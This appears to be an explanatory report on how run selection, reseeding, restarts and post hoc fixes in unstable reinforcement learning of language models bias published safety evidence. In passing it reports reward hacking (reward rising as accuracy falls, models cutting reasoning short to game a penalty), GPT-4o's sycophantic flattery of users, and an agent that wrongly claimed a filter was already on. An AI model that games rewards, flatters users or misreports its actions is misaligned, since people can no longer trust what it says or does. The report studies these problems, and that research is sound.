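# How unreported restarts and seed selection in unstable training distort safety evidence

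## What goes on between a training run and a published result?

Run selection means choosing which training runs of an AI model to report after seeing how they turned out. It matters most when training is unstable, as it often is when developers use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Some runs fail outright, and two runs of the same setup can produce models that behave differently. Researchers restart, repeat, repair or abandon runs. Most of this is routine, and a paper need not mention any of it. But in a safety paper, the missing runs can change what readers should believe about a training method, a danger or a product.

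### Runs, recipes and checkpoints

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, the software feeds the model some examples, measures how far the output is from the target, calculates which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the error, and moves the weight slightly that way. Each step has almost no effect on its own, but many thousands of them turn random numbers into a model that writes fluent text.

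Reinforcement learning replaces the target with a score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The model receives a prompt and writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The model therefore writes its own training material. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that the quality of this material depends on what the model has learned so far. A small early difference in the model's responses changes what gets scored, which changes every later update.

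A *run* is one execution of a training procedure from a given starting model, whether it finishes, fails or is abandoned. The *recipe* is everything people deliberately choose about the training: the data, algorithm, settings and starting model. During a run, the software saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints* or snapshots.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model, which validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. In a hypothetical example, a team trying to reduce sycophancy designs a reward that favours standing by a correct answer, then tests its models on 500 questions in which the user wrongly objects. The starting model gives in on 40 percent of them.

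The team runs its recipe ten times. Two runs collapse, meaning performance suddenly drops and does not recover without intervention. The other eight produce models that give in on 12, 15, 18, 27, 30, 33, 36 and 41 percent of the questions. In its paper, the team reports only the results at 12, 15 and 18 percent and claims that the technique cuts sycophancy from 40 percent to 15, averaged over three seeds. The average over all eight finished runs is 26.5 percent.

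### What a seed fixes

Runs of the same training recipe differ because training involves random choices. A *seed* is a number that fixes these choices by setting the starting point of the software's random-number generator. The choices it covers vary between studies. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used models whose pretraining seed set both the initial weights and the order of the data. The seed for the later safety training set only the order of the examples. In reinforcement learning, the seed can also determine which words the model samples when it writes responses.

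Fixing either the initial weights or the data order does little to reduce the variation between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much final error varied across five small models per condition. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed.

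Training runs with the same seed can still produce different models. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the total. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI training, split a sum among many cores, and in some operations the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. According to *Reproducibility* (2026), a manual page for the widely used training library PyTorch, the order varies in this way by default in several common methods of computing attention, a core operation in language models, during the pass that calculates weight updates. Results may also differ between software releases and hardware platforms, even with identical seeds, according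 to the same page.

Reinforcement learning can introduce such differences in another way, because the model must generate text during training. Thinking Machines sent one model the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness in word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The answers varied because the server handled different numbers of requests together, which changed the order in which it added numbers. Modified code made all 1,000 answers identical but ran more slowly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces similar differences to the number and version of the GPUs, and finds them worst in models that reason at length, where an early rounding difference can change all the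 reasoning that follows.

Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run twice with the same seed and bit-identical starting weights. They gave the resulting models the same safety training and compared which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) worked on each. The results had a correlation of 0.985 between models built on the same pretraining run, but only 0.844 between same-seed reruns, barely above the 0.814 between models from different seeds. Publishing the seed is good practice, but on this evidence it does not let anyone else recreate the run.

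### Noise in the test and variation between runs

A model's score also wobbles for reasons unrelated to training. Another 500 questions would give a slightly different figure, and so might asking the same ones again. This is testing noise, and the error bars in papers often cover nothing else. Between-run variation is the spread of a measurement across runs of one recipe with different seeds. If a team tests *R* runs on *n* questions each, and treats questions and runs as independent draws, the uncertainty in the average has two parts:

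$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{R\,n}$$

Here σ²_run is the variance between runs and σ²_test is the variance between questions. Adding questions shrinks only the second term. In the invented example, 500 questions measure each published model to within about 3 percentage points. A million questions would make that measurement almost exact but would still give readers no information about the other seven runs.

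Whether scores vary more with the training seed or with the evaluation depends on the experiment. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek, using supervised training on worked examples. They trained one configuration with three seeds, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The usual error bar for a test of that size was ±3.4 points, and every improvement they had spent weeks interpreting was smaller than the gap between seeds. But in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), three independent training runs differed by only about 0.3 points, while retesting fixed checkpoints gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points.

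To distinguish variation between seeds from variation between games, researchers have to measure both. In *Let's Play Again* (2019), Clary, Foley and colleagues trained game-playing programs from ten seeds each and had every trained program play 100 games. In one set, all ten seeds produced much the same distribution of scores, so with only a few games per program, chance variation could have been mistaken for a difference between seeds. In Space Invaders, the scores formed two clusters that appeared only when the seeds were pooled. Scores also jump from one checkpoint to the next within a run, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages over the last few checkpoints before estimating seed noise.

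### Five choices that can go unreported

A team can discard a run, restart it with a new seed or changed settings, pick a checkpoint, or make a post hoc fix. These steps are normal, but they mislead readers when the team chooses them based on how the run turned out and doesn't report them.

Discarding a run is harmless if the reason has nothing to do with the recipe, such as a full disk or somebody loading the wrong file. Dropping the two collapsed runs in the example is different, even though nobody looked at their sycophancy scores first, because anyone thinking of adopting the technique will want to know if it fails in one run out of five. Patterson and colleagues observe that scientists who run rats through mazes commonly exclude poor performers, because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no such knowledge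 to justify excluding runs. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed runs, Verma (2026) describes the field's published record as "by construction, the small fraction of runs that worked", though this is an engineer's judgement and not based on a count.

*Reseeding* means running the same recipe again with a new seed after an unwanted result. It is reasonable for someone who needs one good model, and it can be done openly. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, for example, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each design with 100 seeds, kept the seed with the lowest error on validation data, and reported its error on separate test data. The comparison between designs is fair because all of them were treated the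 same way, and readers know they are seeing the best of 100. Readers of the sycophancy paper, by contrast, would take "three seeds" to mean three attempts, when there were ten. Clary and colleagues class seed selection as a multiple-comparisons problem, because the top scorer among many noisy candidates probably owes some of its score to luck.

A *restart* resumes training from an earlier checkpoint. Restarting after a hardware failure is routine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large reinforcement learning run that saved a checkpoint every two steps, so a trainer failure would lose at most two steps of work. Changing the settings during a restart is a bigger intervention. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers do this in a live run. They read the model's responses, repair a faulty reward or revise a recipe that has stopped producing gains, and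 resume from a checkpoint when the change requires it. Tang and colleagues built a system of AI agents to do the same job, and it made 20 changes in one run. A model trained this way comes from a sequence of recipes, so a reader who starts from scratch with only the final settings is trying something that the original team never tried. To address this, Tang and colleagues record which checkpoints the current run descends from and which attempts were abandoned.

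A paper can disclose a restart briefly. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports in an appendix that one run exceeded a limit on errors in its checking software. The researchers raised the limit from 5 to 10, resumed from checkpoint 45 and repeated five updates, so the 100-update result took 105 computed updates.

Picking a checkpoint is often sensible, since the last one need not be the best, but it matters which test is used to pick it. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared checkpoints on a development set of 150 items, chose number 100, and only then ran the final test of 945 items. Suppose instead that the sycophancy team's 27-percent model had stood at 16 percent a few hundred steps before the end, and that the team found this by running its 500 questions on every checkpoint. Publishing the 16 percent would credit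 the technique with a drop that may be due to chance. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) avoids the choice by using the final checkpoint throughout, and states that each condition rests on a single training run.

A *post hoc fix* is a change to data, reward or settings that a team makes in response to a result. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery, as users would hope. Verma took one unstable search agent through five versions and documented each. A fix weakens the evidence when the team tests the repaired recipe on the same questions that exposed the fault and presents the recipe as its original plan. The repair may have taught the model little beyond how to pass those questions.

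### Three kinds of safety claim

How much the missing seven runs matter depends on what the paper claims. The claim "This technique reduces sycophancy" covers every run of the recipe, including runs other teams have yet to start. Patterson and colleagues compare a single trained agent to one rat and the algorithm that produced it to a subspecies. One rat's trip through a maze is not enough to describe its subspecies. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) make the same distinction in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* and warn that fixing the seed can limit a conclusion to that seed.

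To judge the technique, a reader needs to know how many runs the team started, whether all of them used the same recipe, and why seven are missing. The reason could be innocent. A power cut might have stopped seven runs before anyone had measured anything, in which case the remaining three are a small but fair sample. Or the seven might have used an early version of the reward with a bug in it, and the three are all the runs that used the corrected recipe. But the seven might instead have collapsed or stayed sycophantic, as in the example, and "averaged over three seeds" would be true in all three cases.

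Showing that a danger is real takes far less evidence. Suppose that one of the ten models had learned to agree with users who plan to stop taking prescribed medicine. Publishing that model alone would establish that the recipe can produce such behaviour, even if the other nine behaved well. Patterson and colleagues would call this a demonstration, which they distinguish from a scientific study of how an algorithm behaves. Both are useful, but confusing them does harm. Here, the mistake would be to conclude from one model that the recipe tends to produce the behaviour. Readers need the full count to know whether it appeared in one model out of ten or in all ten. If the team also kept adjusting the setup until the behaviour appeared, readers need to know about the adjustments to judge how far the danger extends beyond that setup.

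The claim "this released model is safe" concerns a single checkpoint. If the team ships the 12-percent model, its users will never encounter the other nine, so the recipe's average is irrelevant to that claim. Tests on a sibling model are a poor substitute for tests on the released one. Chang and colleagues compared models from different pretraining seeds and found that the attack template that worked best on one was also the best on the other in only 27 percent of pairs. The same problem can arise in a company's release process. For GPT-4o updates, OpenAI often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into one model, which it evaluated for launch. Before the April 2025 release, each change had looked beneficial alone, but the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy, and no launch evaluation tracked sycophancy.

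The unpublished runs still matter for judging the shipped model if the team chose it because it scored lowest on the 500 questions. In that case, 12 percent is probably too low, and a reader should ask how the model did on questions that weren't used to choose it.

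## Why do reinforcement learning runs fail, and what do teams do next?

Two of the ten runs in the sycophancy example collapsed. Real runs also collapse, often after hundreds of steps of steady improvement. The cause may be a numerical problem, a model that has stopped varying its answers, or a reward that the model can earn without doing the task. Teams usually repair the run and continue training. The cause of the failure therefore affects which runs are published, and the repair affects which training recipe the surviving runs followed.

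### One token, two probabilities

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually involves two programs. The *sampler*, or inference engine, generates responses quickly. The *trainer* takes those responses, calculates the probability of each token in them and computes the weight update. Both programs load the same weights, but they use different code for the same mathematics, so their rounding errors differ and they can assign different probabilities to the same token. Engineers call this *training-inference mismatch*.

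The gap between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities is tiny for most tokens but large for a few. In an example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), a model was answering a competition maths problem, and the sampler wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The trainer had identical weights but gave its highest probability after "states" to a colon and a line break. The gap is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a small numerical difference can send a token to different experts, and the effect then carries through every later layer.

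The *importance ratio* measures the disagreement on a single token:

$$k_t = \frac{p_{\text{trainer}}(y_t \mid h_t)}{p_{\text{sampler}}(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here *y_t* is the token and *h_t* is all the text before it. The ratio is 1 when the programs agree. *LongCat-Next* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and as low as 0.01 in the trainer. For the other tokens in the same response, the two probabilities differed by only about 0.001. A token with a probability of 0.4 in the sampler and 0.01 in the trainer has a ratio of 0.01 / 0.4 = 0.025.

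Suppose the sampler reaches this point in a response 100 times. It picks the token about 40 times, but under the trainer's probabilities it should have picked it once. An uncorrected update counts every occurrence in full, so the token gets 40 times the weight it should. If responses containing the token happen to score above average, the update makes it more likely, and the sampler then produces it more often. The LongCat team saw this loop fill its training data with garbled text.

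Multiplying each occurrence by the importance ratio corrects the average, since 40 × 0.025 = 1. But the same correction can make updates unstable when the trainer gives a token a much higher probability than the sampler does. A token with probability 0.01 in the sampler and 0.4 in the trainer has a ratio of 40. It appears once in 100 visits, and that appearance counts 40 times, so a single rare token can dominate an update. Yu and colleagues calculated that on one trained mixture-of-experts model, exact correction raised the upper limit on the update's squared error more than twentyfold. Engineers therefore cap the ratio, often at 2, which makes updates steadier but leaves some bias.

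The ratio also doesn't correct for the text that follows the odd token. The sampler keeps writing, and the trainer learns from the continuation of a sentence that it would almost never have produced itself. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) examined a related case, in which the model's weights had changed since the sampler wrote the responses. Removing the low-ratio tokens from the update did not prevent collapse, but removing the tokens that came after them did.

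Averaging over a whole response can hide the problem. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 0.025 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is still 0.996. The LongCat team found that capped corrections delayed the failure by only a few steps, and it ended up discarding any response in which even one token's two probabilities differed by more than a set amount.

### Entropy collapse and reward hacking

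A run can also fail because the model stops varying its answers. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The formula, as *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives it, is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. Entropy normally falls somewhat during training, because a model becomes more confident as it learns. In *entropy collapse*, the model settles on one way of answering before it has found a good one.

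Learning then stalls for a mechanical reason. GRPO, a common training algorithm, draws a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update favours responses with a positive *A*. If all the responses are alike, they earn the same reward, every numerator is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes research agents that reached this state and went on making long series of nearly identical searches.

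Fixing entropy collapse can cause the opposite failure, an entropy explosion. The entropy of Verma's search agent collapsed at step 30 in the first version and exploded in the second and third. The LongCat team also saw entropy explode when its model produced garbled text.

*Reward hacking* means earning reward without doing what the designers wanted. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) shows an extreme case in small neural networks trained without an answer key. The reward depended on agreement with the majority of the network's own answers. The runs that collapsed would have looked best by reward alone, because the network gave the same answer to every input, which raised the reward to its maximum while accuracy fell to chance.

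Other failures have narrower causes. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), small models learning to use software tools began inserting the special markers for tool calls into ordinary prose, although their underlying abilities seemed largely intact. Supervised training on tool-use examples beforehand stabilized one model, but another still collapsed occasionally.

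### What the 2026 experiments isolated

Several causes can operate in the same run, so researchers have tried removing them one at a time. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* describes VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on maths problems, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a standard sampler. They used a simple algorithm that makes only one update from each batch of responses, so that no other stabilising technique could mask the effect of the mismatch. The vLLM run improved until about step 280, then its validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.534.

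Only the sampler differed, so the mismatch was enough to make the run fail. That comparison used one seed. The researchers also compared the two samplers using GRPO on smaller models, and repeated that test with two more seeds. VeXact stayed stable each time. In the original small-model comparison, one vLLM run lost more than half its reward in 650 steps, partly recovered, and fell to almost nothing after step 1,665. A standard warning signal, an estimate of how far each update shifts the model's probabilities, stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling.

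*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the instability to the optimisation instead. In the paper's experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model collapsed near step 300, as the mismatch climbed. Cutting the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by a factor of ten kept the mismatch low, even though the arithmetic in both programs was unchanged. The paper concludes that training moves the weights into regions where small numerical errors grow. Smaller updates help because progress shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, while the damage from noise shrinks with its square, so halving the rate halves the progress per step but cuts the damage to a quarter.

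Zhang and colleagues turned this into a schedule that halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. The interval depends on an early warning, a sudden surge in response length. In the 4-billion-parameter model, responses grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 110. Intervals of 125 and 204 steps both prevented collapse, but 250 only postponed it. A model twice the size had its surge at step 90 and did best with an interval of 160. From these results they derived the rule that the interval should be about 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurs. The rule fits both models, but it was derived from their results, so only runs on other models can test it.

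*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) splits the mismatch into the numerical difference between the sampling and training programs and *policy lag*, which arises because large systems save time by letting the sampler use old weights while the trainer continues updating. In three 40-step runs of each configuration on arithmetic puzzles, the numerical part stayed roughly constant. The lag grew because a biased update widened the gap between old and new weights, which biased the next update further.

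The right remedy depended on whether the sampler used low-precision numbers or old weights. One correction matched the 46.5 percent accuracy of ordinary training in the first case, but reached only 12.2 percent in the second.

These studies disagree about the main cause of collapse, but their results are mostly compatible. If a collapse needs both numerical errors and large updates, removing either one would stop it. The results are harder to reconcile on whether the numerical errors grow during training. Zhang and colleagues updated the model only once per batch, so policy lag cannot explain the growth they saw. Li and colleagues limited their runs to 40 steps to avoid collapse, which may be too few to reveal a change that took 300 steps to appear elsewhere.

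The remedies have an uneven record too. Switching to FP16, a number format with finer resolution, did not prevent Zhang and colleagues' run from collapsing. This doesn't contradict the VeXact result, because FP16 reduces the mismatch without eliminating it. Capping each token's importance ratio did prevent collapse in their experiment, but the LongCat team found that it delayed collapse by only a few steps. Some mismatch may also be harmless. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, found that penalising every disagreement between the two programs slowed learning and lowered the final result, and that penalising only the larger disagreements worked better.

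Finding the cause of a collapse takes a lot of compute. In *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that a single training step of DeepSeek-V3.2, a large mixture-of-experts model, occupied 512 chips for about 50 minutes, or 427 chip-hours. They built a smaller proxy by keeping only 16 of the 256 experts in each layer. A step then took 64 chips about 12 minutes, or 12.8 chip-hours, a 33-fold reduction.

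Researchers planted two faults in a smaller model and its proxy to test whether a proxy fails in the same way as its original. One fault lowered the precision of a probability calculation, and the other switched off the weight updates. The proxy's measurements went wrong in the same direction as the original's, but by different amounts. But these faults were known, and the proxies are much weaker than the original models. The DeepSeek proxy solved 58.5 percent of a set of school maths problems, while the original solved 95 percent. It is still unclear whether a proxy would reproduce a collapse that nobody yet understands.

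### Repairs chosen after the damage

Few teams have the resources for a full diagnosis, so they try likely fixes. Obvious first steps are to lower the learning rate or filter the data, as the LongCat team did after tracing its trouble to a few tokens. A team can also change the number format, although Liu and colleagues warn that the narrower range of FP16 makes numerical overflow more likely. *Long-MDR* describes another option, a *rollback*, which is a restart that deliberately discards the training done since an earlier checkpoint. When entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped rising, the team returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes with a lower learning rate and a stronger bonus for varied output.

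Restarting with a new seed is the simplest repair, but it can hide a fault in the recipe. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a small language model to agree with its own most common answers. With a training setting called *c* at 0.14, six of seven runs across several learning rates collapsed, while none of seven collapsed at 0.18. A team that used 0.14 and kept trying until it found the one combination that survived could report a successful run without learning that its recipe usually fails.

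In each case, somebody saw a result and changed the training because of it. Another team can follow a recipe that specifies in advance exactly when to roll back and what to change, but would find it much harder to copy an engineer's judgement at step 600.

Suppose one of the sycophancy team's runs collapses at step 600. The team restarts from step 400, halves the learning rate, filters out garbled responses and finishes at step 1,000. Its paper lists the lower learning rate and the filter. No run has used those settings for the first 400 steps, so the team has never tested the published recipe from start to finish.

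A run that starts at a lower learning rate might well behave differently. When Zhang and colleagues trained at a tenth of their usual rate, the run surged suddenly at around step 1,500, whereas the faster run had climbed evenly until it collapsed. The lower rate therefore did more than slow the run down. A reader who starts at that rate might get a worse model, a better one, or a new kind of failure.

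### The OPT-175B logbook

Teams were patching training runs before the current wave of reinforcement learning. Meta AI's OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters released in 2022, was unstable during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The repairs were much the same as in reinforcement learning. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of interruption.

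The first was broken hardware. The team used 992 graphics processors, and over two months hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They took more than 100 machines out of service and estimate that there were also over 70 automatic restarts. None of this required a change to the training recipe, so the 35 manual restarts should not be read as a count of unstable training.

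Training was also unstable. At times the training error shot up, and the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. It chose checkpoints partly by what had happened after them, looking for ones where the model's internal signals had gone on to shrink instead of growing without limit. Early in the run, it lowered the limit on the size of a single update from 1.0 to 0.3. It tried a simpler optimisation method, saw progress stall, and switched back. It also moved to a newer version of its training software partway through.

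The team originally planned to raise the learning rate for 2,000 steps and then lower it steadily. The paper plots the "empirical" schedule, which includes all the changes the team made during training. Earlier, the team had left parts of a large text collection out of the training data, in some cases because they seemed to make a much smaller model unstable. Meta released its logbook along with the code, and the paper refers readers to the logbook for the exact changes. Outsiders can therefore see that the final model came from a series of improvised settings, which a list of the planned settings would not have shown.

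### Why failed runs are not a random sample

Leaving out a collapsed run can bias the results, because the technique under study may have caused the collapse. Runs that stopped because a machine broke can be left out without introducing this bias.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) studied rewards that encourage short reasoning. All the models received a bonus for brief correct answers, and some also received a penalty for long wrong ones. The researchers tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and training collapsed at every one, with shorter reasoning and lower accuracy. Under such a penalty, a short wrong answer scores better than a long wrong one, so a model can gain by giving up early. Excluding the collapsed runs would have removed all the study's evidence against the penalty. The collapses came only with sustained training, so a team that stopped early could have published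 the penalty as a success.

In the same study, one run without any penalty also collapsed, after starting from a different initialisation. A collapse alone therefore does not show that the technique being tested caused it. To separate the penalty's effect from the background failure rate, a reader needs to know how many runs collapsed with the penalty and how many without it.

An alignment technique could cause collapses less directly, by making a model write longer responses, in which more numerical error can build up. Zhang and colleagues proved that the resulting error in the update has an upper limit that grows with the square of response length, so tripling the length raises the limit ninefold. The collapsed runs might then be the ones in which the technique had changed the model most, and the surviving runs would provide little evidence about what happens when it takes full effect.

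Sometimes nobody can find out why a run failed. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with world models, programs that learn to simulate their surroundings. On one task, five of eight runs with identical code collapsed. The same eight seeds produced no collapses on another task, so the seeds alone did not cause the failures. The researchers suspected a restart in one of the failed runs, but they ruled it out because recreating its effect in healthy runs did comparatively little harm.

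The researchers could not identify what separated the runs that failed from those that survived. An earlier version of their paper reported a correlation measured on a single run, but it did not hold in the other runs they checked.

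## How much do results change when only the seed changes?

Runs that finish without collapsing can still give different results, which reinforcement learning researchers knew before the technique was applied to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for running. They repeated the training ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard significance test found the difference statistically significant (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

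Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will show a much larger gap between the groups than others. The p-value therefore shows that runs that differ only in seed can produce such a gap, but not how often they do. The example still mattered in practice because, as Henderson and colleagues note, papers at the time often averaged results over fewer than five runs, and some reported only the best few of a larger number.

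The spread depended on the algorithm and the task. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the 95 percent interval for the average score was 2,854 to 3,076 for the algorithm used in the ten-run experiment and 607 to 2,370 for a second algorithm, DDPG. These were tiny networks that learned from scratch, whereas a language model can already write fluently when reinforcement learning begins, so the 2017 figures don't establish how much language models would vary.

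### Testing published models again

Some claimed gains in mathematical reasoning were smaller than the noise in the tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine published models 20 times each, changing only the seed that determines which words a model samples. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on two competition exams with only 30 and 40 problems, where one more correct answer adds about 3 points. Moving a model to a different computing cluster shifted its score by up to 8 points.

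The researchers then retested models whose developers had reported gains from reinforcement learning, averaging ten tests on each of the small exams. Many of these models were built from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had been trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. That starting model averaged 28.7 percent on the AIME 2024 exam. The three Open-RS models, whose developers had reported large gains, averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 percent, and none improved by a statistically significant amount. Of the models built from that starting model, only DeepScaleR improved significantly across the exams, reaching 37.0 percent on AIME 2024.

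Reinforcement learning did better when it began from a base model. One such model's score rose from 64.3 to 79.4 percent on a 500-problem test. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions also gave gains that held up.

All of these seeds were test seeds. Each published model came from a single training run, so testing DeepScaleR ten times can show that this checkpoint beats its starting point, but not that a second run of the recipe would. Finding out requires training again, which several groups did in 2026.

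### A click that some runs learned and others did not

In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) retrained a 35-billion-parameter computer-use agent, a model that operates a computer through screenshots, clicks and typing. On a replica of the job site Indeed, the agent had to switch on a filter for remote jobs. It never clicked the filter, and wrote in its reasoning that the filter was already on. Sahu and Pandey used a second model to supply the correct action for each screen, then trained the agent to imitate those corrections while also training it with reinforcement learning.

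They ran this repair with five seeds and tested each resulting agent on 21 screens from fresh attempts at the task. The agents chose the right action on 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 percent of the screens, compared with 5 percent before training. These percentages don't measure how often the agents completed the task.

An earlier draft of the paper reported no successes in 14 and concluded that training could not teach the click at all. The five new runs averaged 53 percent success, and Sahu and Pandey withdrew the conclusion. They also withdrew a finding about how much data a repair needs. With a single seed, success on another skill had climbed smoothly from 47 to 82 percent as training examples increased from 4 to 16. When they repeated the experiment with three draws of data, the averages went from 44 to 25 to 40 percent.

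The 53 percent average describes the Indeed runs poorly because few of them came near it. In a set of ten runs, about six clustered around 80 percent and four around 9 percent. The evidence for two separate clusters is only suggestive (p = 0.07). If they are real, the repair usually works but sometimes fails completely, whereas the average makes it look as if the repair half works every time.

The seed itself turned out to be a minor cause. Sahu and Pandey trained on three separately collected batches of data, with eight seeds for each, and divided the variation among its sources. On the Indeed click, the standard deviation was 0.26 for the choice of batch, 0.12 for the seed, 0.10 for the choice of test screens, and 0.22 for differences between runs that none of these explained. Squaring these figures turns them into variances that add up, so the batch's share is

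$$\frac{0.26^2}{0.26^2+0.12^2+0.10^2+0.22^2} \approx 0.48$$

By the same calculation, the seed accounts for 10 percent, and 34 percent is unexplained. When the researchers retrained one configuration without changing it, its score went from 5 percent to 86 percent. Fixing the seed would have done little to make the result repeatable, which fits what Chang and colleagues found in their same-seed reruns.

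How a team varies its data can also hide instability. When Sahu and Pandey trained on independently collected batches, 3 of 10 runs failed badly. When they drew all their training sets from one batch, none of 24 runs failed badly and the standard deviation halved.

Other repairs to the same agent varied much less across seeds. Teaching it to declare a task finished worked on 97 percent of screens, with a standard deviation of 6 points over five seeds. Sahu and Pandey suggest that a single fixed command is easier to learn reliably than an exact position on a screen.

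They also estimate how variation as large as that of the Indeed click would affect other research. If single runs vary by about 30 points, the difference between two of them varies by 30 × √2, or about 42 points. A true improvement of 7.7 points, which another group had reported on a test of phone-using agents, would then appear as a loss between 33 and 44 percent of the time. This estimate is not a measured error rate for the field, because the 30 points come from one difficult click, while the phone test averages over many whole tasks.

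### A fine-tune with one bad run in three

In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek reasoning experiment, three runs of one recipe scored up to 7.7 points apart. Their model also had about 35 billion parameters.

| Run | Average score | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line | Words of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 |
| Second | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 |
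| Third | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 |

The second run scored 20.6 points lower than the first in logic. Because the average covers three subjects, this accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between the two runs' averages. For each logic question, the model must label a statement true, false or unknown. In one comparison, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled correctly from 84.7 percent to 17.3 percent, because it answered "unknown" instead. Its results on false and unknown statements barely changed. The model had acquired a different default answer, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos doubt that its ability to reason had changed.

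Other behaviour hardly varied. All three models reasoned in Greek, as they were trained to, and at similar length. The base model had not reasoned in Greek in any of 1,000 attempts, so one run was enough to show that change.

The accuracy results were less reliable, and the researchers had to discard five conclusions they had already written down. They had also kept the 15,607 training examples that scored highest for well-structured reasoning, but the same number picked at random did almost as well (69.0 against 69.5). One effect on accuracy survived, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training. It is smaller than the gap between seeds, but it is based on 15 separately trained models instead of two.

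Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning of small add-on weights, so large differences between runs are not limited to reinforcement learning.

### Runs that came out nearly the same

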